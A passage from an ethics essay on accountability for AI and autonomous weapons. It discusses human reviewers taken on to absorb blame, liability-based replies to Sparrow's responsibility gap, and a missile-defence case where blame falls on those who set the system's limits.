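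The reviewer may also make the results worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that adding a person generally reduced performance when the AI was better than people, but that the combination did better than either alone when people were better. A company that adds a reviewer only to take the blame may therefore increase the harm that the reviewer is blamed for.

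The main reply to Sparrow is that people often answer for things they did not choose at the time. Employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, and manufacturers pay for defective products even if nobody was careless. New EU rules explicitly extend this liability to software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that anyone in the American armed forces who authorises, directs the use of or operates an autonomous weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Sparrow's commander could not predict which target the weapon would select, but could still be blamed for switching it on near a crowded town.

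This reply is better, but when hundreds of engineers, managers and officials each made a small contribution, every one of them can blame the others, while the operator is easy to identify. Compensation alone does not solve this, because a large company can pay without changing anything. The organisation should therefore name a person who approves the machine's limits, knows its tested error rate and has the power to refuse. It should also record that approval before anything goes wrong.

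### Two seconds to act

Suppose a missile will hit a warship in two seconds, and the defence system can still destroy the missile by firing at once. If a person must decide whether to fire, the ship will probably be hit, since drivers in experiments took longer than two seconds on average just to begin responding. The navy could look for ways to detect missiles earlier, keep the ship out of range, or accept the loss. Someone who consistently holds that a person must decide has to accept such losses, and may reasonably do so for weapons that target people. Requiring the crew to approve each shot would not prevent the losses, and would make the sailor at the console answerable for an impossible task.

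If responsibility rests with those who set the limits, the system is allowed to fire. If it hit a friendly aircraft, investigators would ask the engineers how often they had tested it against such aircraft, the officials why they had accepted the error rate, and the captain why the automatic mode was on with friendly aircraft nearby. The sailor would answer for anything they could have done earlier, such as reporting a faulty radar that morning, but not for the last two seconds.
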